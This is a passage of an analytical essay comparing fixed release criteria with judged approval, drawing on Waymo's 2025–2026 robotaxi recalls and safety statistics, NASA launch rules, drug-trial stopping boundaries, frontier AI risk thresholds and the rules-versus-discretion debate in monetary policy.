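By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway operations: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the company had planned to reach 20 cities that year. Waymo's recall filings show roughly how its fleet grew. The school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488.

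Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those empty miles still put other road users at risk, which is a reason for the board to cap miles rather than rides.

The expansion also brought a series of faults:

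| Period | Fault | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Software fix from 5 November; board decided on a recall on 2 December |
| 20 April 2026 | An empty car slowed but did not stop for a flooded 40 mph road | Restrictions the same day; board decided on a recall on 24 April |
| April and May 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times | Freeway restrictions; board decided on a recall on 8 June |
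| 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | National freeway halt after California's ban; recall, with no final fix yet |
| By November 2026 | A car collided after the officer directing it was obstructed | Software update complete on 6 November, then a recall |

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts June's construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, and a spokesperson called the November ones "largely isolated". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May.

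In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, Claims Journal reports. In November NHTSA also asked whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked, because most of the violations it was looking into happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The company's safety statistics are nevertheless very good. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with a little over 1,000 for human drivers. The previous update, published in June (Waymo 2026), covered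 220 million miles and gave almost the same percentages.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller reduction of 68 per cent. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo did less well in Austin, which CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies as the exception.

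Like the company's 2025 figures, these are weak evidence about freeways, because the human crash rates on Waymo's safety data page are for surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are similarly cautious, noting that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

### How much the record reveals about the decisions

The statistics are good evidence that the cars Waymo has approved for city streets, taken together, injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but they are weaker evidence that the approval process is good. If the cars are very safe, a lenient board and a strict one will both have excellent figures. The lenient board would do noticeably worse only on the occasional release that should have failed, and an average over 270 million miles can easily hide one of those. Outsiders also can't count the board's false no-gos, because they don't know how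 many safe releases it has held back.

Individual faults are more informative. The August 2025 software got through the approval gate but made the cars pass stopped school buses in a way they had not before. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case on 22 September, shortly after the broad release, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. A fixed limit on crashes would also have missed the fault, because there were no crashes. A fixed limit on passing stopped school buses would have worked if somebody had thought to write one and the tests had included enough buses.

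Waymo could respond quickly to the flood because it used its own judgement. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car drove on towards the water, and the same day the company restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A company that had to wait for a set number of incidents before acting would have been slower.

Waymo's record on freeways is worse. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and a week later it decided on a recall. NHTSA's copy of the recall report shows that Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. The decision to return therefore looks like a false go, at least for construction zones.

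It is less clear that a fixed test would have prevented it. The closed-lane incidents that Rivers takes from the November recall documents begin on 1 October. If there were none earlier in the summer, the cars would also have passed a test requiring sixty clean days on freeways. A fixed rule might have helped more later. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, yet Waymo still had cars on freeways on 9 November, when three more entered closed lanes. A written trigger, such as an automatic halt after three entries in a month, could well have taken the cars off freeways sooner. Perhaps Waymo had such a trigger and set it too high or waived it, but outsiders have no way to find out.

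### Strict and lenient judgement look the same from outside

Two companies could adopt Waymo's twelve criteria and its committees and still make very different decisions. One board might refuse any release that misses a target for pedestrian safety, while the other approves releases that miss three targets if the managers seem confident. Their published descriptions of how they decide would be identical. Outsiders might eventually be able to tell them apart from years of crash data, but by then the company with the lenient board would have expanded many times.

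This is the main objection to the way Waymo decides, and it holds even if Waymo's board is very strict. Koopman's advice to state release criteria in advance would partly answer it. A reader who knew the targets could at least see which ones a release had missed and ask why the board had approved it anyway.

Waymo presents the 2025 paper as disclosing more about safety processes than any other driverless car company had. On the missing numbers, Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first work out which measures are suitable for adding up the remaining risk. They have a point about common standards. If every company chose its own measure, the public could not compare their numbers, and setting a benchmark too early could commit the whole industry to a poor one.

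But this is a reason not to impose Waymo's targets on other companies, and Waymo could still publish them without anyone else's agreement. Goodhart's law is also a weak excuse for not publishing them, because the engineers who might be tempted to optimize for the targets already know them.

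## Mixed designs with fixed floors and a judged approval

The invented freeway operator can use both its fixed test and its board, and let either one stop the expansion. The company sets floors in advance and does not expand a system that misses any of them, however good its other results are. If the system meets every floor, the board looks at everything else, including the eight lane entries, and may still refuse.

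Let Fᵢ equal 1 if the system meets floor i and 0 if it does not, and let J equal 1 if the board approves and 0 if it refuses. With n floors, the decision is

> D = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ × J

where 1 means go and 0 means no-go. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the board can turn a pass into a no-go but cannot turn a failure into a go. Waymo's board, which has no formal ranking among its criteria, can do either.

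### Three floors and a board

Suppose the operator has three fairly loose floors, for injury crashes, closed lanes and emergency scenes. An unsafe car has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each floor, and a safe car has a 3 per cent chance of missing it. (A limit of three injury crashes in 4 million miles, instead of two, would give chances of 43 and 2 per cent.) Suppose also that the board, deciding alone, would approve 20 per cent of unsafe cars and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. Nobody knows what these rates are for a real board.

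If all the errors are independent, an unsafe car meets all three floors 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). The board then approves it 20 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of approval is 2.5 per cent. A safe car meets all three floors and is approved 82.1 per cent of the time (0.97³ × 0.9), so the operator holds it back 17.9 per cent of the time.

| Gate | False go, independent errors | False go, some faults hidden from everyone | False no-go |
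|---|---|---|---|
| Floors alone | 12.5% | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Judgement alone | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Floors and judgement | 2.5% | 10.9% | 17.9% |

The third column shows the results when errors on unsafe cars are not independent. In this scenario, one unsafe car in ten has a fault that no floor and no board member detects, perhaps because all the evidence comes from the same simulator or the same dry summer. The other nine are easier to catch than before, so that each floor still passes half of all unsafe cars and the board still approves a fifth. The combined gate now lets through more than four times as many unsafe cars as with independent errors. Adding more floors of the same kind would not bring the share of unsafe cars that pass below 10 per cent. If every car the board approved also met the floors, the floors would add nothing.

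Adding a floor based on a different kind of evidence therefore helps an operator more than adding a fourth test on the same miles. The operator could also ask board members to write down their view of the residual risk before they learn whether the car met the floors.

Floors also limit the damage a bad board can do. If the members approved every car put in front of them, the false-go rate would be 12.5 per cent with floors and independent errors, and 100 per cent without floors.

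### When the extra caution is worth it

Suppose 20 of 100 cars that come up for approval are unsafe. If errors are independent, adding the board to the floors prevents two false goes and causes about seven more false no-goes. Adding the board is therefore worthwhile only if a false go is at least 3.7 times as bad as a false no-go. With the hidden faults, it must be at least 5.2 times as bad.

A robotaxi company might not reach that ratio by counting injuries alone. If its freeway cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause about seven extra injury crashes a year, not many more than the five or six they would prevent if they were four times as safe.

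The better reason for the asymmetry is that a company can usually correct a false no-go. It might lose 200 days of benefit while it collects more evidence, but it can then open the freeway. After a false go, it can withdraw the cars but cannot undo the injuries, and a regulator may close the whole freeway service, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. A developer that has published an AI model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies. The case for a double veto is therefore much stronger for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon than for adding ten streets in a city where the cars already drive.

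### Gates for new products

Companies that develop new products have used mixed gates since the 1980s, when Robert G. Cooper, a Canadian business scholar, devised the stage-gate process. At each gate, senior managers apply must-meet criteria, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the product is legal and technically feasible. A single no normally stops the project. The managers then score the remaining projects on should-meet criteria, such as the attractiveness of the market, and a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

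Stage-Gate, the company that promotes the process, lists four possible decisions: go, kill, hold and recycle. Recycling a project means repeating the previous stage and gathering more information, according to the management site Mind Tools. These options would be useful to the freeway operator because its engineers would learn very little from a plain no-go. "Recycle" would mean correcting the lane fault and driving the test miles again. "Hold" would suit a car that is ready before the roadside crews are, and "kill" would mean giving up on freeways with that vehicle.

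A common complaint is that the gates are too lenient. According to the consultancy McKinsey, companies rarely delay or halt funding at a gate, so the people involved treat it as a formality and have little incentive to prepare. McKinsey recommends its own "decision gates" instead, but Cooper himself also calls for tougher gates that stop weak projects before the company spends more on them.

By contrast, *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product managers' association PDMA, argues that gates should maximise "learning velocity" because AI now lets firms build and test prototypes in days. This advice is sensible for a prototype in a simulator, but on a public freeway other drivers share the risk while the company learns.

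### Launch commit criteria and readiness reviews

NASA's rules on lightning nearly match the formula above. NASA (2023) sets launch commit criteria, conditions that must all hold before a rocket may lift off, and requires "clear and convincing evidence" that the launch violates none of them. For example, a rocket may not fly through a cumulus cloud whose top is at −5 °C or colder. The operator must also wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, unless the cloud that produced it is more than 10 nautical miles from the path and ground sensors have shown a weak electric field for 15 minutes.

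That exception shows how a fixed rule can avoid some false no-goes without giving anyone discretion on the day. NASA also forbids operators from switching off an instrument to make it look as though a criterion is met. For lightning hazards that the criteria do not cover, judgement can only add a no-go. If the weather team sees such a hazard, it reports it to the official with final authority over the launch, who judges whether it is real and must not launch if it is.

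Two American rockets had triggered lightning before NASA and its partners applied the criteria rigorously. Apollo 12 recovered, but Atlas/Centaur-67 was destroyed in 1987. NASA reports no further cases at launches in the United States. This is good evidence that the floors keep rockets from triggering lightning, though it doesn't show how many harmless launches they have delayed.

Weeks before the countdown, NASA also holds a flight readiness review, which is mostly a judgement. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) records a "go" on 12 March for a crewed flight around the Moon, on condition that the remaining work was finished. KRDO reports that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, gave no specific numerical estimate of the risk, although NASA had published such figures for earlier missions. According to KWBU (2026), a senior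 official at the review asked for dissenting concerns, and attendees then sat quietly for a while to give people time to raise them.

A "go" at the review did not relax the limits that apply during a countdown. Those limits had already halted a count in a fuelling rehearsal that February. A hydrogen leak rose above 16 per cent, and the ground launch sequencer, which runs the last minutes of the count, stopped it with 5 minutes 15 seconds to go, as Josh Dinner describes in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks*.

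A driverless-car project in Germany instead set a floor on the evidence required for release. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe how the project released four prototypes in five stages, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track. Early in development, the team fixed which documents each stage would require, including a formal release of each component by the engineers who had built it. An outside certification agency recommended for or against release, and a committee then judged the residual risk. Engineers could trace a delay to a particular missing document, but the committee could still refuse a release when the file was complete.

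### Stopping a drug trial early

In many large drug trials, an independent monitoring committee looks at the results while the trial is still running. Every look gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective. With five looks at the usual 5 per cent level, such a drug has about a 14 per cent chance of seeming effective at least once. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary, which is very strict at first. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the first of five looks requires a difference that chance would produce about five times in a million, and the last requires one that chance would produce about four times in a hundred.

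Committees treat such boundaries as guidance. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a drug for heart failure, the early difference in deaths crossed the boundary for benefit, but the committee let the trials continue. By the end, the difference had shrunk and was borderline significant.

If the committee continues the trial after the drug crosses this boundary, it can only reduce the chance of a false claim of benefit. If it stops the trial and claims a benefit before then, it loses the boundary's protection against a false claim. The boundary is therefore a floor for an early claim of success, and once the drug crosses it, the committee judges whether to approve the claim. If the drug seems to be hurting people, the committee can recommend stopping without waiting for that boundary.

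In a drug trial, the sponsor usually does not see the interim comparison, and the committee's members do not work for the sponsor. Waymo's board lacks this independence from the company whose expansion it approves. Caution also has a drawback in drug trials, because some patients go without a drug that may work while the committee waits for firmer evidence.

### Risk limits behind capability thresholds

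A developer of AI models has to decide what its floors should measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that a company first decide how much risk of harm it will accept. The company would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to that harm, and use it to work out the capability at which the risk would become too high and the safeguards that would reduce it to an acceptable level. The company would base most decisions on the resulting capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

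Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model causes a biological attack to succeed, and expects ten serious attempts a year. The model may then add at most 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success. If safeguards block 99 per cent of the help an attacker could get, the company can deploy a model that would add as much as 1 in 100 without them. Its evaluators can then look for test results that indicate a capability of that size. If there were a hundred attempts a year, the permitted capability would be ten times lower.

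Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run more thorough evaluations, or notify its board of directors or a regulator, which might have a veto.

They also describe a design with two limits, which is common in other industries. In British nuclear safety, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Only this middle range calls for much judgement, but it spans a factor of a hundred.

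Later work has refined the proposal very little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are the practical choice for now and that risk thresholds are hard to apply. It adds "outcome-based" thresholds, for which a company names the disasters it wants to prevent and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a route to one of them. How to combine the different kinds of threshold remained an open question.

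### Floors that never bind and floors that seem to be enough

A company that sets its floors very low can get credit for having them with little inconvenience. Suppose each of the operator's three floors let through 95 per cent of unsafe cars, and all errors were independent. The three floors together would let through 86 per cent. Adding the board would bring the false-go rate down to 17 per cent, hardly better than the board's 20 per cent on its own. The operator's 100 cars could drive California's minimum of 50,000 test miles per phase in two and a half days.

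A company can check its floors by applying them to old releases that it later had to recall. Waymo's August 2025 software, for example, made cars pass stopped school buses. If that software would have met every floor, the floors need revising. A floor that has never stopped a release may still be sound, since engineers may have worked hard to meet it, but the company should be able to give an example of a release it would stop.

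The opposite mistake is to treat the floors as sufficient. Board members who see three passes may feel that a refusal needs special justification, and their meeting becomes a formality. The operator then has the error rates of the floors alone, with five times as many false goes as the combined gate in the independent case. Requiring the board to explain its approval without citing the floors would help, as would NASA's practice of asking for dissent and then waiting.

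### Who may waive a floor

Some floors will turn out to be wrong, and a company that can never waive one will sometimes hold back a safe system. But waivers quickly reduce the floors' benefit. An unsafe car misses at least one of the operator's three floors 87.5 per cent of the time. If the company waives the misses for half of those cars, the combined false-go rate rises from 2.5 to 11 per cent, even if the board judges each car independently of whoever granted the waiver. If the board grants its own waivers whenever it wants to approve, the floors no longer constrain the board and the rate returns to 20 per cent.

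Waivers can also become routine, as they did for the shuttle's booster seals before the Challenger launch in 1986. A successful flight after a waiver looks like evidence that the floor was too strict, even though a car with a 1 in 50 chance of a serious crash each day would also get through most days without one.

| Condition on a waiver | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Somebody must explain why this miss is acceptable | Staff copy the last explanation |
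| A different decider | The people who want the launch cannot excuse the miss | The decider depends on them for promotion or information |
| An expiry date | The exception ends unless somebody renews it | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Publication | Outsiders can count the waivers and challenge them | The company publishes late or leaves out the details |

There is little direct evidence on which of these works best. Having someone else decide probably matters most, because the other three still let the people who want to expand approve it themselves. NASA gives this role to its Technical Authorities, engineering and safety officials outside the project's chain of command. They must approve any tailoring of the lightning criteria to a particular programme. Under NASA's older guidance, *Waiver FAQs*, a lead authority for each requirement handles requests and finds out which other authorities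 have to agree.

NASA also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception. An operator that proposes an alternative lightning criterion must show "clearly and convincingly" that it is at least as safe, which is a much harder test than whether anyone can prove the launch is dangerous. Some NASA requirements are less firm. Under the *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), a commercial spacecraft that fails to meet requirements gets no certificate, but NASA can approve variances, so the strength of the floor depends on how freely NASA grants them.

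An expiry date keeps a waiver from becoming an unannounced amendment to the floor. The operator might limit each waiver to one city and sixty days, and allow no second waiver of the same floor. If the problem came back, the company would have to fix the car or openly amend the floor for all later decisions. People considering the amendment could then examine the written reasons for the waiver. Publication adds outside pressure, but it works slowly if the waiver has already put the cars on the road.

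NASA's hydrogen limit shows what an open amendment can look like. SpaceNews' *SLS tanking test* reports that the limit was 4 per cent during a fuelling test in September 2022, and that engineers continued the test when a leak on a smaller line reached 5 per cent. NASA set the 16 per cent limit after the first Artemis mission, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). Evidence supported this fourfold increase, which might otherwise look suspicious after trouble with leaks. Aerospace America reports that an outside agency had tried and failed to ignite hydrogen at that concentration. NASA also made the change between missions, when no rocket was waiting on the pad, and it stopped the next rehearsal when the leak exceeded the new limit.

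## When temptation outweighs flexibility: the lesson of monetary policy

NASA changed its hydrogen limit during a quiet interval, but a central bank seldom gets one. It decides on interest rates several times a year, and at most of those meetings it would like a little more growth than it has. Economists have argued for decades about whether a central bank should follow a rule or use its judgement, and their models show fairly exactly when a binding rule is worth the loss of flexibility.

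Until 1977, judgement seemed bound to beat fixed rules. As the economist Stanley Fischer described the old argument in 1988, a central bank with discretion could always adopt any policy that was desirable. The case for rules therefore rested on doubts about central bankers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, Milton Friedman doubted their knowledge and their tools, while Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan thought they would create too much inflation to raise revenue by printing money. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a central bank can do worse with discretion than with rules even if it understands the economy perfectly and wants exactly what the public wants.

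### Houses on a flood plain

In one of their examples, a government would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams and levees to protect houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, the government's best option is to protect them, and everyone knows it. So people build on the flood plain, and the government pays for levees it never wanted. A law against building there would have left the government better off.

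Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if a government allowed this every time, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. It arises because people act in advance on what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents", in contrast to a game against nature, where a farmer's announced irrigation plan, for example, has no effect on the rain.

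Their mathematics also has an exception. Doing what is best at each date is also the best plan overall if nobody's earlier choice depends on the later policy, or if that choice doesn't affect the outcome.

### A central bank that wants a little more output

Suppose firms and workers agree wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, turns out higher, labour is cheaper than either side intended, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level. Output also depends on shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, which nobody can foresee when setting wages. Measured from its normal level, output is

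> y = π − πᵉ + ε

where ε is the shock. It averages zero, and its variance σ² (the average of its square) measures how large the surprises tend to be.

The central bank dislikes inflation, but it would also like output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes keep employment lower than the public would like. Its loss, which it tries to make as small as possible, is

> L = ½[aπ² + (y − k)²]

Here a is the weight it puts on inflation and k is the temptation. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, use this model without the ½, which doubles every loss and changes nothing else.

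The bank chooses inflation after it has seen the shock, when wages are already fixed. A little more inflation costs it aπ per unit and, by raising output, gains it k − y. It stops where the two are equal, which gives π = (k + πᵉ − ε)/(1 + a). Firms and workers can do this calculation too. They do not know the shock, so they use its average of zero and expect πᵉ = (k + πᵉ)/(1 + a), which works out at k/a. Actual inflation under discretion is therefore

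> π = k/a − ε/(1 + a)

The first term is pure waste because everybody expects it and builds it into wages, so it does nothing for output. The second term is useful because the bank cushions the fall in output from a bad shock by letting inflation rise.

Suppose a = k = 1 and there are no shocks. Under discretion, people expect 1 per cent inflation and get it, output is normal, and the loss is 1. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, output would still be normal and the loss would be only ½. But once people expect zero inflation, the bank can cut its loss to ¼ by creating half a point of inflation, which raises output by half a point. People foresee this, so a bank that isn't bound can't get them to expect zero inflation, and it ends up with the loss of 1. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, find the same order in a slightly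 different model: cheating is best, keeping the rule is second and discretion is worst.

With shocks, the average loss is ½[k²(1 + a)/a + σ²a/(1 + a)] under discretion and ½[k² + σ²] under a rule of zero inflation. Discretion is better only if

> σ² > k²(1 + a)/a

| Policy, with a = k = 1 | Average loss, σ² = 1 | Average loss, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rule, π = 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
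| Ideal rule, π = −ε/(1 + a) | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In this example the two policies perform equally well at σ² = 2. A fixed rule does better when the temptation is large relative to the surprises. Because k is squared, doubling the temptation quadruples the variance of surprises needed to justify discretion. This result does not depend on how honest or clever the bankers are. Kydland and Prescott likewise say that their case for rules does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil".

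The ideal rule in the last row keeps the response to shocks and avoids the wasted inflation, but it is hard to write down. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff finds the same trouble with unforeseen events and catch-all clauses that the freeway operator had with its test. He adds that a long list of precise exceptions would make it hard for the public to check the bank's compliance. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules for the same reason. They suggested that Congress might pass such rules with a two-year delay before any change took effect, which is similar to the notice period for loosening a gate but much longer.

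### Holding a central bank to its promise

A central bank that breaks its promise this year may lose people's trust next year. In Barro and Gordon's model, people respond to cheating by expecting the high discretionary inflation for one year, then trust the bank again. If the bank has promised zero inflation, its gain from cheating equals the loss from a year without trust. But the loss comes later and the bank discounts it, so the promise is never quite believable. If a loss of 1 next year counts as q today, the lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) of the discretionary rate. That is about 3 per cent when q is 0.95 and a third when q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expect governments to discount the future heavily in wartime, and a company with six months of cash left presumably does too.

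Longer punishments would strengthen the promise. But if people cannot tell cheating from bad luck, they will sometimes punish an honest bank, so the best punishment probably has a limited length. Barro and Gordon admit they cannot explain how the public would settle on a particular length. Rogoff calls reputation "quite fragile" for much the same reason.

Another remedy is to let somebody else decide. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, recommends a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation three times the public's weight would choose π = ⅓ − ε/4. The public's average loss would then be 0.87 when σ² is 1 and 1.81 when it is 4, both lower than under discretion or the zero rule. A banker who cared only about inflation would deliver zero every year, with the same losses as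 the zero rule, so the ideal weight is large but finite. It also depends on the size of the shocks, and is about 3.2 times the public's weight when σ² is 1 but only 1.9 times when σ² is 4. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, likewise conclude that a central bank should be more independent when there is more to gain from surprise inflation, and less independent when shocks are larger.

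Politicians who appoint a central banker stricter on inflation than they are will complain that interest rates are too high, but sensible ones will reappoint the banker anyway. Delegation fails if politicians can overrule the banker immediately, so it depends on the committees, debates and other delays that slow a legislature.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposes changing the banker's pay rather than the banker's preferences. If the banker loses exactly k for each point of inflation, the penalty cancels the temptation and leaves the response to shocks unchanged. The result is the ideal rule, with losses of 0.75 and 1.5. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem, because the government that must enforce the penalty faces the same temptation. Ainowaihi and Levine,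 in *Independent but Accountable*, accept that both sides may want to renegotiate, but note that the public can see them do it. Such a contract may therefore work mostly through reputation, by giving the public a definite commitment to judge both sides against.

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a conservative central banker and can dismiss the banker only by incurring a penalty, so the banker gives way when a shock is extreme and holds firm otherwise. A simpler version uses the zero rule, with a penalty of 0.4 for abandoning it. Suppose there is no shock in three years out of four on average, and in the remaining years a shock of +4 or −4 with equal chance, so that σ² is again 4. In an ordinary year the bank would gain only about 0.33 by abandoning the rule, so it keeps it. In an extreme year it would gain at least 2, so it abandons the rule and responds to the shock.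 The average loss, including the penalty, is about 1.67, compared with 2.0 under discretion and 2.5 under the rule without an exit. If there were no penalty, the bank would abandon the rule every year, and the result would be the same as discretion.

Florez-Jimenez and Parra-Polania reach a similar result in *Forward Guidance with an Escape Clause* for the promises about future interest rates that central banks make in deep recessions, when rates are already near zero. A promise with an announced threshold for abandoning it beats discretion in all such recessions, while an unconditional promise does so only in the most extreme 16 per cent.

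Many central banks have settled on inflation targeting. They announce a target inflation rate, use their judgement about how to reach it, and explain their decisions in public. Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, call this "constrained discretion" and contrast it with an ironclad rule. In a speech (Federal Reserve Board, 2003), Bernanke separates the framework for making decisions from the strategy for communicating them. Missing the target does not automatically force a bank to act, so an inflation target is more like one of Waymo's targets than a floor, except that the bank publishes the number.

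Most of these models have the government choose once and for all, but Haubrich and Ritter let it wait and commit later. In their numerical example, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion whatever the current shock. But a government that could still commit next year did best to wait when the current shock was large, which was about 30 per cent of the time, or about 35 per cent with 10 per cent more variance. A company in the middle of an incident may likewise have a good reason not to commit to fixed criteria yet. That reason is unlikely to last for years. In the same example, the chance that waiting is best five years in a row is about 1 in 400.

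### Independence and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control made little difference to the level or variability of growth and unemployment. The inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to a Macmillan textbook chart, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

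This roughly matches the model's prediction that discretion produces extra inflation without extra output. It fits Rogoff's account of a conservative central banker less well. Such a banker responds too little to shocks, so growth and employment should vary more in countries with independent central banks, but Alesina and Summers found little sign of that.

Later writers doubted how much the comparison proves. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that economists do not agree on a definition of independence and that scoring it is subjective. Researchers mostly judged independence by the banks' statutes, but a government can still pressure a bank whose statute looks strong. The period also includes years of fixed exchange rates, when many countries had little control over their own inflation, as well as years of floating rates. More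 seriously, independence may not be the root cause of low inflation. A public that hates inflation may both create an independent bank and vote out governments that let prices rise, and sixteen countries are too few to separate the two effects. The correlation is consistent with the theory, but it would be rash to conclude that a country could lower inflation just by rewriting its central bank's statute.

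### A bank that declines the temptation

McCallum's more basic objection was to the derivation's assumption that the bank takes expectations as given and exploits them whenever it can. A banker who understands the model can see that this is futile on average and stop doing it. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, McCallum accepts that the temptation exists. He thinks the Federal Reserve of the 1990s would have preferred unemployment of 4.0 to 4.5 per cent over 5.5 to 6.0 per cent if it could have had it without inflation. But he thinks central bankers can want this and not act on it, while still responding to shocks. In the example, such a bank would follow the ideal rule and need neither a contract nor a conservative governor.

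He is right that nothing compels the bank to give in, but the bank must also persuade everyone else that it won't. Suppose people expect 1 per cent inflation, as they would under discretion, and the bank delivers zero. In a year without shocks, output falls a point below normal and the loss is 2, twice what it would have been had the bank given in. Restraint reduces the loss only after people have learned to expect it, which may take several such years.

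Central banks have not always shown restraint. McCallum compares American interest rates with a formula by the economist John Taylor, which raises rates when inflation or output is too high. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, actual rates were at least 3 percentage points below the formula, and for a while in early 1980 they were more than 10 points below. McCallum's explanation is that some important central banks had not yet accepted that inflation depended on monetary policy. If so, the 1970s are poor evidence for time inconsistency, because the banks were mistaken rather than tempted, though the period is hardly evidence of restraint either.

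### Promises about expansion

In a decision about expanding an AI deployment, other people's expectations of what the developer will do correspond to expected inflation in monetary policy. The time-inconsistency argument applies only if those people act on their expectations before the decision comes up.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build pick-up bays for the invented freeway operator. If the city builds them and the operator keeps to its test, the city gains 4 and the operator gains 10, in arbitrary units. If the operator opens freeways after failing the test, it gains 13 and the city loses 6. Once the bays are built, an operator that has failed the test gains more by opening freeways anyway. The city foresees this and refuses to build, so both get nothing. The operator would be 10 better off if it could make itself unable to open freeways after failing, so it has a selfish reason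 to want that constraint.

Rival developers may rely on each other in the same way. If an AI developer promises not to release its next model until certain safeguards are ready, competitors who believe the promise can spend longer on their own safeguards. Once they slow down, the first developer has more to gain by rushing. Competitors who expect this won't slow down in the first place. Riders also rely on promises. They might sell a car because they trust the service to stay safe, for example, though most can switch back fairly quickly.

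In these cases the remedies from monetary policy carry over reasonably well. An operator that needs permission from twenty more cities has a reputation to protect. It could also post a bond that it forfeits if it launches after a failed test. A developer's policy with an escape clause, such as Anthropic's, restrains the developer only if invoking the clause would harm it more than an ordinary launch would benefit it.

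A floor with a board behind it also gives up less flexibility than the zero rule does, because the board can still respond to bad news. The nearest equivalent in the example is a ceiling that lets inflation go below zero but not above. With the occasional shocks of +4 and −4, the ceiling reduces the average loss from 2.5 to 2.0, the same as under discretion. Surprises are therefore a reason to avoid a floor mainly when they show that it was too strict. Nobody has measured k or σ² for a robotaxi company or an AI developer, and both are probably large, so we cannot use the inequality to decide which kind of gate such a company should have.

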